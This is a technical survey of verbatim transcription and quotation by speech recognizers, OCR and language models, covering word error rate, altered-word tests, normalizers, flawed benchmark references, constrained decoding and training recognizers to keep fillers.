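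Another weakness of WER is that it can exceed 100%, because a model can insert more words than the reference contains. It also gives each edit the same weight. In an example from *mu-bench* (2026), a multilingual speech benchmark, the reference is "this is a cat". Both "this is the cat" and "this is a cap" have a WER of 25%, but only the second names a different thing. Gardella and colleagues found that changed names had little effect on error rates in the Uruguayan archive. They suggest labeling names, dates and identifiers in advance and scoring them separately, which seems worth the effort for legal and historical documents.

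### A test that separates reading from guessing

Clean, ordinary text can't separate reading from guessing, so a tester has to make the likely text differ from the text on the page:

1. Take a text whose exact wording is known.
2. Alter some of the words and keep a list of each original and its altered form.
3. Render the altered text as a clear page image, or record someone reading it aloud. To test plain copying, paste it into the prompt.
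4. Do the same with the unaltered text, using the same font and layout or the same voice.
5. Ask the model to transcribe both versions, with the same instructions.
6. Score each output against the version the model received, and count how often the original form of an altered word came back.

The unaltered version is the control. If a model misreads 3% of the chosen words in both versions, the alterations probably had no effect and the model just reads poorly. If it misreads none of them in the control but returns the original form of 30% of the altered ones, it is very likely rewriting. Lee and colleagues also excluded any document that a model failed to process in one of the conditions, such as by repeating itself endlessly, so that the averages covered the same documents.

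A slightly altered word gives a model an obvious word to restore, while random letters don't. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested the document reader DeepSeek-OCR on text in which 5% or 10% of the words had either two letters swapped or all their letters shuffled. Comparing mild and severe changes like these can help show whether a model is correcting words or has general trouble with strange strings.

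Wang and colleagues altered only words that had at least four letters and occurred once on the page. They replaced one lowercase letter in each word, skipped replacements that produced an existing word, and left headings, tables, formulas and numbers alone. They then extracted the text from the finished PDF to confirm that the page contained the altered spellings. Each page had only three or four alterations. A page with 40 misspellings would be more efficient, but it might also make clear that the errors are deliberate, and a model might then copy them more faithfully than it would copy a stray typo.

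Comparisons between languages can depend on whether alteration is measured in words or characters. Korean words are short, so altering the same share of words changes fewer characters in Korean than in English. Lee and colleagues found that this made models look more robust in Korean. When they instead altered about 5% of the characters in each language, models looked more robust in English.

A higher error rate on altered text doesn't by itself prove that a model rewrote the text. *Reading or Guessing?* scrambled characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic and tested two traditional OCR programs for comparison. Their median CER also rose, by between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, which suggests that unfamiliar letter sequences are somewhat harder to read even without a large language model. In Arabic, a letter's shape depends on its neighbors, so scrambling also changes how the letters look. Moving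 whole words avoids this problem because the image of each word stays the same. The most direct evidence of rewriting is how often the model restores the original word, and studies that report only the change in error rate lack this evidence.

Speech needs different alterations, since a listener can't hear most misspellings. A tester can add a repetition or a filler, use a nonstandard form such as "I seen him", or replace an expected word with a surprising one. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) uses the ALME benchmark, whose creators edited part of a real recording's transcript and then generated the new version as synthetic speech.

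Synthetic speech can garble words, which would make a faithful transcript look wrong. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept a synthetic clip only if at least one of 11 speech recognizers transcribed its entire script exactly. Between 84% and 93% of the clips passed, depending on the set. This filter was reasonable for that study but would be risky in a test with altered words, because it would throw out any clip that all the recognizers had rewritten. Human listeners would be a better check there.

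### Normalizers that hide errors or create them

Many speech researchers use the program that OpenAI released with its Whisper model to normalize transcripts before scoring them. For English, it removes fillers and punctuation and converts capital letters to lowercase. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of African speech that mixes languages, also deletes a fixed list of fillers such as "uh", "um" and "hmm".

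Suppose a witness says "um I uh I did not see him" and the model returns "I did not see him". The model has deleted three of eight words, for a WER of 37.5%. If the scorer removes fillers first, the model has deleted one of six words, for a WER of 16.7%. If the witness hadn't repeated "I", this second score would have been zero. A benchmark that removes fillers before scoring can't show which model is better at keeping them.

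The deleted words can also matter for other uses. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (2026) tested programs that label what a speaker is doing in each turn of a conversation, such as asking or acknowledging. Heavy normalization made them less accurate. On one dataset, most of the loss came from deleting short responses that define some of the labels, while removing fillers had a less consistent effect.

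Normalizers can also give correct transcripts a high word error rate (WER). *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) gives the example of the reference "Width is 0.01 mm." The Whisper normalizer treats "mm" as a hesitation sound and deletes it. If the model wrote "Width is one hundredth millimeter", which means the same thing, its WER would be 133%. For a series of spoken numbers, "One hundred, two, one, one" against "100, 2, 1, 1", the WER is 400% because the normalizer joins the reference into "10211".

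But skipping normalization causes problems too. Kacprzak and Fraś compared two correct transcripts of Polish parliamentary speeches, one with numbers in digits and the other with numbers in words. The WER between them was more than 2%, and it fell to zero when a better normalizer converted both to digits. The choice can also change which system scores better. Against an English reference with spelled-out numbers, a version of Whisper prompted to spell out numbers had a WER of 8.38%, compared with 8.46% for ordinary Whisper. After the researchers standardized the numbers in the outputs and the reference, ordinary Whisper had the lower WER, at 7.87% to 8.36%.

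*Preference-ASR* (2026) takes a more promising approach by letting the instruction determine the normalization. If the user asks for fillers, the scorer keeps them in both texts, and if the user asks for capital letters, it doesn't convert to lower case. Normalization steps that don't conflict with the request still apply. The scorer still changes every filler to "um", so it wouldn't count replacing "uh" with "um" as an error. That is probably fine for a court transcript but might not be for a linguist. Other researchers split WER into content errors and style errors, as the section on speech explains.

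### References that are wrong

People usually write the reference transcripts for a benchmark, and they make mistakes or tidy what they hear. An exact transcript then scores worse than one with the same mistakes and edits as the reference.

Lebryk and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume AI measured how often this happens in a study published in August 2026. They tested 11 open speech recognizers on the English part of VoxPopuli, a widely used benchmark of European Parliament recordings. To find errors in the reference transcripts, they looked for places where four of the recognizers all disagreed with the reference in the same way. When they scored one of those four, they relied on the other three. They found 1,113 suspected errors, affecting 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. Human annotators had independently marked 93% of the suspected errors.

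The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors, even though the audio contradicted them. The other five had a WER of 6.5% or more and reproduced at most 10%. All four models used to find the errors were in this second group, so the method might favor models like them. However, the pattern was similar on the errors that human annotators had marked, where the six reproduced 38% to 52% and the other five 7% to 19%.

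The clearest case is the opening "thank you, Mr President", which speakers in the Parliament often say and the VoxPopuli references routinely omit. On clips where this opening was audible, five of the six models never transcribed it, and the sixth did so 6% of the time. When the researchers cut the audio down to just the opening, the same models transcribed it 67% to 100% of the time. The models could evidently recognize the words but left them out when they processed the whole clip.

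The researchers also silenced numbers in the recordings. On LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobooks, the top models still produced the correct number about 40% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because a model can infer the missing number from context and the rates were only slightly higher than on new recordings. In a third test, six of the 11 models matched each benchmark's convention for writing "Mr" or "Mister" significantly more often than chance would predict.

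The behavior seems to depend on how the benchmark's recordings sound. Cohere Transcribe reproduced 30% of the errors in the original clips, but 6% after the researchers added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end. The researchers then collected new Parliament recordings from June 2026, which is later than any of the models' training data. Every model reproduced between 7% and 19% of the errors in these recordings, and the clear gap between the two groups disappeared. The study doesn't establish how the models learned to do this. Some speakers appear in both the training and test parts of VoxPopuli, but the models reproduced no more errors for those speakers than for others.

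A rough calculation suggests that the effect is large enough to influence rankings. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, reproducing 25% of the errors instead of 5% lowers WER by about 0.6 points. The worst of the six top models beat the best of the other five by about 0.7 points. At that 3% error rate, a perfect transcript would have a WER of around 3%, and a model could score below that only by copying mistakes. Hume AI has some interest in this result because it offers its own benchmark, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), but the check against human annotations makes the main finding fairly convincing.

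A developer who wants a verbatim transcript and picks the model with the lowest WER may get the one that most often leaves out what the speaker said. One remedy is to listen again to passages where several models agree with each other but not with the reference transcript. A test with deliberately altered text mostly avoids the problem because the tester already knows the correct wording.

### Judges that accept a paraphrase

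Researchers often use a language model as a judge because it can overlook unimportant differences. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of predictions by language models, uses one so that "the FBI" counts as a match for "Federal Bureau of Investigation". That is sensible for checking whether an answer is right, but in a copying test, the judge could accept the substitution the test is supposed to detect. A judge also has its own language prior and might overlook "prbolem" for the same reason the transcriber did, although none of these studies tested that.

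*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) changed legal citations to point to a different page of the same court case, then asked models whether the cited page supported the statement. In the basic setup, the 11 models caught only 37% to 61% of the changes. They tended to accept a page on the same topic without checking whether it made the precise point. The task tested judgments of support rather than copying, but a model that overlooks a wrong page because the topic fits may well overlook a wrong word that fits the sentence when checking whether text was reproduced exactly.

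More detailed instructions may help. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026) used a judge model to match citations of German laws, which can appear in several forms, and told it to tolerate differences in abbreviation, spacing and case but require the exact section, article and paragraph. Even so, anyone using a judge this way should first test it on pairs that differ by a single digit or letter.

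For most copying tasks, a program should make the comparison, and a judge should handle only questions that a program can't answer. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, a program checks whether each quotation appears in the cited section, and a language model then decides whether the quotations that passed support the claim.

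## What prompts, constrained decoding and copying by program can fix without training

A program that can compare a copy with its source can also correct the copy or make the copy itself. This can guarantee exact wording, but only if the source is available as text. Instructing the model to copy exactly takes almost no effort and also works for recordings and page images, but it doesn't guarantee exact wording.

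### Instructions and settings

The most detailed recent evidence on instructions is about rewriting. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, April 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised 300 personal stories, including oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. Each model revised every story with three different prompts. One asked it to "improve" the story while preserving its meaning, another just to "rewrite" the story, and the third to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone".

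The study measured 13 features of style, such as the frequency of contractions, commas and first-person pronouns. For each feature, it divided the average change across 300 pairs of originals and revisions by a standard deviation, which gives an effect size called Cohen's d. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. The table shows the average effect size over the 13 features, ignoring whether each went up or down.

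| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Asking the models to preserve the voice reduced the average change by only about a third. With the "improve" prompt, contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%. One writer's "We'd been friends since year 9" became "We had been friends since Year 9", and "reoccurring" became "recurring". Contractions fell most in the oral histories, which are transcripts of speech.

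The instruction worked better against additions than against removals. It cut the increases in emotion words and word length by roughly 55%, but it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") by only 10% to 15%. GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrected on contractions, using slightly more of them than the originals contained.

All three prompts asked for a new version of the story, so the study is only indirect evidence about copying. A model might do much better if told to return the text unchanged. Van Nuenen cites Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that models asked for "minimal edits" or only grammar fixes could still change the meaning substantially and remove a lot of first-person wording.

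*Reading or Guessing?* prompted two Qwen3-VL models to transcribe the page exactly as it appeared and keep all characters. Scrambling the letters of the Greek text still raised their median character error rate (CER) by 17 and 42 percentage points. The study didn't run these models without the instruction, so the errors might have been worse without it. The section on page images covers a more direct test, in which models were prompted not to correct what they read.

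Another easy option is to lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. This didn't help with the personal stories, where the pattern of changes was almost the same at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. A lower temperature could even make the rewriting more consistent, because at zero the model always writes the most likely word, even when the original uses a different one.

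### Searching for the quotation

If the source is text, a program can check a quotation by searching for it. A check-and-retry loop could work like this:

1. The model returns a quotation and names the document it came from.
2. A program searches that document for the quotation, using matching rules like those in the previous section.
3. If it finds a match, the program replaces the model's version with the characters in the document. This also removes any differences that the matching rules ignored.
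4. If it finds no match, the program looks for the most similar passage in the document and uses that, provided it is similar enough.
5. If no passage is similar enough, the program asks the model to try again. After a set number of failures, it reports that it has no valid quotation.

Such a search would have flagged several quotations in Rosenbaum's book, including the sentences credited to Barrett and the real Broussard quotation attributed to the wrong source.

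Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, built a version of this loop into FullCite, a question-answering system that is supposed to follow each claim with a document number and a verbatim quotation. In one example, the document has "culturally responsible learning environments", but the model's quotation has "culturally responsive". The second is the more common term in education, so this looks like rewriting.

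FullCite repairs errors like this by measuring word overlap, the number of distinct words that appear in both passages divided by the number in either. Here the two sentences share 13 of 15 distinct words, for a score of 0.87. FullCite accepts any score above about 0.7, so it restores "responsible".

Word overlap is a crude measure, though. Suppose a transcript contains "The company did not know about the leak" and the model leaves out "not". The two versions share six of seven distinct words, so the program would insert the correct sentence. But the text around the quotation might still claim that the company knew. After a repair, someone should check whether the corrected quotation supports the claim.

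FullCite raises the temperature by 0.5 before each retry, which makes a different quotation more likely but probably makes the model worse at copying any particular passage. Telling the model which words failed the search might work better.

### Allowing only text from the source

Constrained decoding prevents errors instead of dealing with them afterwards, as the check-and-retry loop does. At each step, it blocks any token that would make the quotation differ from the source. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022) described an efficient way to do this that later systems built on.

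Suppose the source is "I seen him leave and I seen her stay", and each word is one token.

1. A program takes the text from each word to the end of the source. This gives nine *suffixes*, from the whole sentence down to "stay".
2. It sorts the suffixes alphabetically, which puts those with the same beginning next to each other. "I seen her stay" comes just before "I seen him leave and I seen her stay". The list of their starting positions in this order, here 5, 8, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 9, is called a suffix array.
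3. The model can start its quotation with any word in the source. Suppose it writes "I".
4. The program looks up the suffixes that begin with "I". In both of them the next word is "seen", so it sets the probability of every other token to zero. Even if the model gave "saw" a 95% probability and "seen" only 4%, it now has to write "seen".
5. After "I seen", the next word can be "her" or "him", and the model's own probabilities decide between them. After "him", the model can only write "leave" or end the quotation.

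A simple index like this is enough for a single document. Large collections usually need a compressed version called an FM-index, which takes much less space than a full suffix array, according to *Infini-gram mini* (2025). *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) points out that the time to find the allowed tokens depends on the size of the model's vocabulary but not on the size of the collection. The program can also constrain only part of an answer, as *RetroLLM* (2024) does with the evidence that a model produces within its answer.

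Constrained decoding guarantees that the quoted words appear together in the source, with any misspellings intact, but not that they are the right words. If someone asks who left, the model could still quote "I seen her stay". The quotation could also mislead by starting partway through a sentence. If the source is "It isn't true that the drug is safe", the model could quote "the drug is safe".

The constraint can also make the model copy the wrong passage, because the program checks only one token at a time. In the FullCite example, the phrase "culturally responsive learning environments" does appear earlier in the document, apparently in a heading. A decoder that allows any continuation in the document would therefore let the model write "responsive learning environments". But a quotation from a student follows the heading, so the model would have to continue with that or stop, and could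 no longer finish the sentence it had started to copy.

*From RAG to RICHES* reduces this risk with beam search, which keeps several possible outputs at once so that one bad choice doesn't ruin them all. *1-PAGER* (2023) also narrows the choice of documents. Once the model has written the search phrase "Ten Commandments", its next phrase can come only from documents that contain those words.

Constrained decoding with a changing set of allowed tokens requires control over the model's token probabilities. Developers can have that control with an open model but usually not with a hosted chatbot.

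### Letting a program make the copy

The most reliable method is to have the model point to the text and a program copy it. The program numbers the lines of the source, the model returns something like "lines 14 to 16", and the program inserts those lines. The model only has to get a few digits right. It can't correct the spelling or lose its place in a row of identical numbers, because it never writes the copied text.

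The model could also return character positions, such as "characters 1,208 to 1,391", which would let it select part of a line. But models process text as tokens and can miscount even simple rows of letters, so numbered lines or sentences are probably safer. If those are too long, the program can number individual words. Numbers also distinguish between identical passages, which matters if someone wants to check the context.

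If the model returns the wrong line number, the program copies the wrong lines exactly. This can be hard to notice because the copied text doesn't look garbled. One precaution is to have the model also return the first few words of the passage, so that the program can check that they match the text at that line number.

A program's copy can only be as accurate as the stored text. The document in the FullCite example contains the phrase "affirm students value", which has probably lost an apostrophe, and a program would copy it that way. If an automatic transcript has already dropped every "um", copying it exactly won't restore them.

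A program can choose the passage as well as copy it. In a method called generate-then-retrieve, the model writes its answer, and a program then searches the source for sentences that match each claim. The quotations are always verbatim, but the program may choose a sentence on the same topic that doesn't support the claim.

### How the methods compared in FullCite

Yeginbergen and colleagues compared these approaches on three sets of questions. ASQA contains ambiguous general-knowledge questions, BioASQ covers biomedicine and ExpertQA covers 32 fields. The table shows how much the quoted passages overlapped with passages marked in advance as the right evidence, scored from 0 to 100. Post-hoc matching is the repair by word overlap described above.

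| Method | Model | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Constrained decoding | Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Post-hoc matching | Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| Prompt only | Gemma-3-12B | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| Constrained decoding | Gemma-3-12B | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Post-hoc matching | Gemma-3-12B | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Generate-then-retrieve | Gemma-3-12B | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |

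Post-hoc matching scored higher than constrained decoding in all six comparisons, although one difference was tiny. Both did much better than prompting alone, except with Gemma on BioASQ, where prompting got the highest score in the table. Generate-then-retrieve did best on ASQA and ExpertQA but poorly on BioASQ.

These scores depend on how often a model quotes and which passages it chooses, as well as how exactly it copies them. A model that copies the wrong sentence perfectly gets a low score, and the prompted models also quoted less often. Yeginbergen and colleagues separately measured how closely the wording of the quotations matched the marked passages. On this measure, Qwen3-8B scored 87.9 out of 100 on ASQA with prompting, 86.3 with constrained decoding and 92.7 with post-hoc matching. So most of the increase from 12.8 to 61.9 probably came from quoting more often and choosing better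 passages, and less of it came from more exact wording.

The stricter methods also failed to answer more often. After three failed retries, FullCite returns a message that it can't answer from the documents. On ASQA this happened 57% of the time with constrained decoding and 42% with post-hoc matching, compared with 0.2% for prompting. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that some documents didn't contain explicit evidence. A tool that refuses half the time would frustrate most users, even though refusing is better than making up a quotation.

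Constrained decoding didn't fix the models' tendency to favor documents near the start of the prompt, either. Each BioASQ question came with five documents, and the first two received 82% of citations with prompting and 84% with constrained decoding.

### Recordings and page images

Searching, constraining a quotation to its source and inserting text by line number all require the source to be a string of characters. Someone would first have to transcribe a recording or a scan, and the transcript could contain the errors that the search is supposed to find.

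Some PDFs are an exception because they contain the original text as well as the page image. But the text stored in a scanned PDF usually comes from OCR software, so it may be wrong too.

A person can compare a recognizer's output with a second recognizer's and look or listen again where they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because several recognizers can leave out the same words, as they did with "thank you, Mr President" in the VoxPopuli recordings. Developers can also take fillers from a recognizer without retraining it and insert them into a transcript, as the next section explains.

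For images, constrained decoding can limit the model to an alphabet, but not to the text on the page. *Reading or Guessing?* tested alphabet limits on Greek and Arabic books. Allowing only tokens compatible with Greek raised the median character error rate (CER) of the two Qwen models by 75 and 62 points, while the equivalent limit for Arabic hardly affected them. One reason may be that the smaller Qwen model had only 769 tokens left for Greek, against 4,197 for Arabic. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-OCR had 3,426 tokens left for Arabic and its CER still rose by 79 points.

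The study also tested *contrastive decoding*, which compares the model's predictions with and without the image and favors tokens that the image makes more likely. This should weaken the language prior's influence, but the results were inconsistent. One version, M3ID, lowered the Qwen models' median CER on Greek by 1.1 and 1.7 points but raised it on Arabic by 7.8 and 2.9. Another, VCD, lowered it on Arabic by 3.0 and 0.5 points and made no significant difference on Greek. These methods are therefore best tested on the intended language and model before use.

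Having a language model correct the finished transcript is even riskier if the goal is an exact copy. In the same study, correction improved the transcripts from four of seven systems on Greek but worsened those from six of seven on Arabic. The correcting model wasn't given the page, so it couldn't distinguish misspellings in the original from those introduced in transcription.

Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, developed a method for models that recite a familiar passage instead of reading it. They created GlitchText, a set of familiar passages with deliberate errors. They found that models relied less on the image as their output got longer, so a test on short extracts could miss much of the problem.

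PAR ("positional perturbation and attention recycling") makes two changes while the model is running. Positional perturbation adds structured noise to the model's rotary position embedding (RoPE), which presumably makes it harder for the model to continue a memorized passage from the preceding words. When there are signs that the language prior has become overconfident, attention recycling moves some of the model's attention back to important parts of the image.

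Yao and colleagues report that PAR reduced CER by 12%, with the clearest benefits on long texts, and that the models kept their general abilities on standard benchmarks. If 12% is a relative reduction, it would lower a CER of 5% to 4.4%, which would be useful but would leave most of the errors in place. PAR also needs access to the model's internals, so someone using a hosted chatbot can't apply it.

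Changes like these can also slow a model down. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) criticizes an earlier method for this and proposes preference optimization instead. The earlier method adjusts a model's internal activations when the image and the language prior conflict. Training takes more work up front but needn't slow down each transcription, and it can have a large effect. A small model corrected 15% of the errors in GlitchText before Wang and colleagues trained it and 3% afterwards (see the section on reinforcement learning).

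## Training speech recognizers to keep every word

Anyone who wants a verbatim transcript depends on the speech recognizer to write every "um", but many recognizers leave most of them out. In *UMAI*, Kim (2026) ran the open recognizer Qwen3-ASR on 4,957 English clips in which speakers say "uh" or "um" 3,072 times in total. It wrote only 713 fillers, of which 704 were correct. Its *precision*, the share of its fillers that the speaker really said, was 98.7%, but its *recall*, the share of the spoken fillers that it wrote, was 22.9%. On recordings of real meetings, recall was 6.6%.

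### Why hesitations disappear

Speech recognizers learn to omit hesitations when their training transcripts omit them. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems*, point out that most large collections of online speech used for training have edited, fluent transcripts. According to McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, developers also often design recognizers to omit hesitations so that the output is easier to read. Many commercial services now have a setting for keeping hesitations, but it works imperfectly.

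Other training transcripts keep every word, and usually no label separates the two kinds. OpenAI trained Whisper, its widely used open recognizer, on 680,000 hours of audio with a mixture like this, and Whisper's output is closer to edited captions than to a verbatim transcript. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) reports that only 7% of the Whisper transcripts contained any filler in a dataset built for recognizing hesitancy. A dropped filler leaves a gap in the transcript's timestamps, so a researcher can still find places where the speaker may have hesitated.

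In July 2026, Wagner and colleagues trained copies of Whisper-medium, a mid-sized version of Whisper, on data in which the verbatim share ranged from 0% to 100%. They scored how well each copy transcribed *disfluencies* (fillers, repetitions, cut-off words and false starts) using F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. With between about 15% and 85% verbatim data, the models sometimes wrote a disfluency and sometimes left it out, and users couldn't control which. At 10% verbatim data, F1 was only 2%. So adding some verbatim transcripts to a large collection of captions may mostly make a recognizer less predictable.

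The original Whisper is unpredictable in the same way. Wagner and colleagues had it produce ten candidate transcripts of each clip and compared the two that differed most. These two typically differed by 15.1% of their characters on meeting clips with disfluencies, and by zero on audiobooks.

Mixed conventions also distort word error rate (WER). Wagner and colleagues divided WER into a content part, the share of words in the intended transcript that are missing from the output, and a style part, which is everything else and so includes any words the recognizer invented. On AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, style made up about 60% of Whisper's WER. On TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, Whisper's WER was 5.7% against a verbatim reference and 7.3% against an intended one, even though it missed the same 3.8% of the content in both cases.

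### Tags that select the kind of transcript

Wagner and colleagues' solution is to label the two kinds of transcript during training and let the user request one of them afterwards:

1. **Make pairs.** Each training clip needs a verbatim and an intended transcript. For about 360 hours of meetings, interviews and other conversations that already had verbatim transcripts, GPT-4o wrote the intended versions by removing fillers, fragments and repetitions. Audiobooks and similar recordings contain hardly any disfluencies, so the same text served as both.
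2. **Add mode tags.** The researchers created five special tokens that mean "verbatim" and five that mean "intended". For each training sample, a program picks a mode at random, puts its tags before the output and uses the matching transcript as the target. The model therefore meets the same audio with both kinds of transcript, and only the tags differ.
3. **Match the tags to the labels.** Some collections mark fillers and repetitions but not coughs or laughter. If they all had the same tags, training would penalize the model for writing "[cough]" in one collection and for leaving it out in another. Three of the verbatim tags therefore cover disfluencies and the other two cover sounds, and each sample gets only the tags that fit its labels. To provide examples of sounds, the researchers inserted recorded coughs, laughs and the like into pauses in 30,000 clean clips.
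4. **Train only the new tokens.** In the first stage, all of Whisper's original weights stay frozen. Training changes only the embeddings of the new tokens, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. There are fewer than 30 of these tokens, and the model has 764 million other parameters.
5. **Train the decoder.** The second stage also adjusts the decoder, the part of Whisper that writes the text, for three passes through the data at a much lower learning rate. Starting from tags that already work makes the model less likely to lose its other languages.

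None of the verbatim training data for these results was in German. The table shows F1 for all disfluencies together.

| Version | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper-medium | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| After stage one, with tags | 53.0% | 78.9% |
| After stage two, with tags | 90.7% | 93.8% |
| After stage two, without tags | 80.7% | 60.1% |

Stage one didn't change any of the weights that Whisper uses to process sound, so Whisper must already have been able to detect many hesitations. The recognizers that left out "thank you, Mr President" on VoxPopuli had a similar ability that didn't show in their transcripts.

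The tags matter most in German, where removing them lowered the score by 34 points, compared with 10 points in English. Adding 10,000 German verbatim samples raised the German score slightly, to about 95%, but lowered the English one to 87.9%.

In English, the lead over other systems is also fairly small. The open recognizer Reverb scored 86.3%, and AssemblyAI's commercial Universal-3-Pro scored 85.8%. In German, AssemblyAI's system scored only 44.5%. The method's advantage may therefore be largest in languages with little verbatim training data. However, German is closely related to English, and the researchers haven't tested a more distant language.

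Both test sets are also easier to transcribe than speech in a clinic or a courtroom, and neither contains spontaneous speech. In the English set, a single speaker reads conversational transcripts aloud. The German set has 202 clips that the researchers recorded themselves, with deliberate hesitations.

Cut-off words were the weakest category, with an F1 of 43.2% in English, compared with 90.1% for fillers and 87.2% for repetitions. Much of the low score comes from spelling. The model wrote something at 95.4% of the places where the speaker cut off a word, but the score also required a hyphen at the end. People would also disagree about whether a speaker said "t- trr- transformer" or "d- tr- transformer".

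With the intended tags, the same model also produces cleaner transcripts than the original Whisper. In English, its WER against the intended references was 9.4%, compared with 14.2% for the original. It inserted fewer unwanted words but omitted more wanted ones (2.7% compared with 1.4%).

Wagner and colleagues also trained ten of the model's attention heads to focus on the stretch of audio that contains each word. This lets the model time words and pauses, and clinicians use these timings when they assess speech. On disfluent speech, the model's start and end times were off by 102 milliseconds on average, compared with 142 milliseconds for the standard tool, the Montreal Forced Aligner, on the same recordings. The aligner was more accurate on fluent reading, where it was off by 19 milliseconds and the model by 36.

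### Adding hesitations to a clean transcript

Many organizations already have accurate intended transcripts of their recordings. Wagner and colleagues trained the model to turn these into verbatim transcripts, a task they call *verbatimize*. The model receives a recording with its intended transcript and has to copy the transcript, inserting each filler, repetition, cut-off word or sound where it occurs in the audio.

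Two kinds of training example discourage shortcuts. In some, the recording has no disfluencies and the target is identical to the clean text, which teaches the model not to invent hesitations. In others, a program capitalizes one to three words in both the clean text and the target. The capitals can't be heard, so the model can get them right only by copying the text. This method is similar to the altered-word tests described earlier, but uses the altered words for training.

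The researchers tested verbatimize on 1,342 meeting clips containing technical terms and names that a recognizer would be unlikely to identify from sound alone. They checked 1,843 uses of these words by hand.

| Version | Rare words preserved | Content words lost | Verbatim WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 6.8% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| With the clean text | 94.1% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| With the clean text and capitals in training | 96.1% | 1.3% | 4.4% |

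The clean text contained all the rare words, so the increase from 6.8% to 96.1% measures how well the model copies rather than how well it recognizes speech. That is still useful, because a recognizer could easily have replaced the same words with more common ones. But the researchers derived the clean text from correct transcripts. If a hospital's transcript had the wrong drug name, a model trained to copy this closely would probably keep the mistake.

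Verbatimize could also supply training data, since verbatim transcripts are scarce and expensive while recordings with clean ones are common.

### Verbatim data, better labels and frozen models

The simplest alternative to mode tags is to fine-tune a recognizer on verbatim transcripts alone. Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024), in *CrisperWhisper*, fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 this way on the AMI meetings, clips of podcast fillers and a cleaned set of read sentences. Word error rate fell from 16.82% to 9.72% on AMI and from 4.01% to 3.26% on TED-LIUM. Most of the improvement came from transcribing words that Whisper had left out, and accuracy on fluent speech barely changed.

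CrisperWhisper can't switch to a clean transcript. In the 2026 tests, its F1 for disfluencies was 73.2% in English and 60.0% in German, well below the model with mode tags. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CrisperWhisper, the older model, because it has no tokens for sounds such as laughter and scored zero on them.

Lin and colleagues compared three ways of handling hesitations in training transcripts. They fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 Turbo, a faster version of Whisper, on recordings of people learning English. "Pure" transcripts left out hesitations and punctuation. "Rich" transcripts included punctuation and marked every hesitation with "#". "Extra" transcripts replaced each "#" with the sound the speaker seemed to have made, such as "um" or "uh". They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to select these sounds based on the recording and the transcript, at a total cost of $5.

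WER was 6.2% with Pure, 7.2% with Rich and 5.5% with Extra. All fillers were removed before scoring, so the 0.7-point improvement from Pure to Extra came entirely from other words. The model left out 1.2% of these words with Extra, compared with 1.6% with Pure. One possible reason is that training on transcripts without fillers teaches the model to skip some sounds, and it then skips a few real words too. The poor result with "#" suggests that an abstract symbol is harder to connect with a sound than "um" is. The scores can't show how many fillers the model kept.

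Kim's method, published in November 2026, leaves the recognizer unchanged and finds the missing fillers in its internal values:

1. Qwen3-ASR transcribes a recording as usual, while a program records some of the values it computes.
2. For each gap between two words, the program uses the recognizer's attention weights to find the corresponding stretch of audio.
3. Simple statistical classifiers estimate the probability that a filler is missing there. They use both the audio and the state of the decoder as it writes the next word.
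4. If the probability is above 75%, the program inserts "[uh]" or "[um]".

Deleting these tags restores the original transcript exactly, whereas fine-tuning could change other words, punctuation or the way the model writes numbers. The method adds 14% to the processing time. It still needs verbatim transcripts to train the classifiers, which Kim fitted on about 67,000 AMI utterances.

On AMI recordings of speakers who weren't in that data, F1 for fillers rose from 12.2% to 82.6%. Recall rose from 6.6% to 74.0%, while precision stayed at 93%. F1 on the read English clips rose from 37.2% to 96.5%, but Kim used those clips to choose the 75% threshold, so the AMI result is a better guide. After reading some of the AMI errors, Kim also decided that words such as "hmm" and "ah" shouldn't count as fillers. Under the benchmark's own rules, F1 on AMI is 78.1%, which is still a large improvement.

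A sample of the remaining errors included 57 fillers that the method had really missed. In 12 of these, Qwen3-ASR had written the filler as another word, and the method never replaces words. In eight, the speaker had said two or three fillers in a row and the method inserted only one. Of 17 fillers that it wrongly inserted, 13 were next to "a" or "the", which can sound like "uh".

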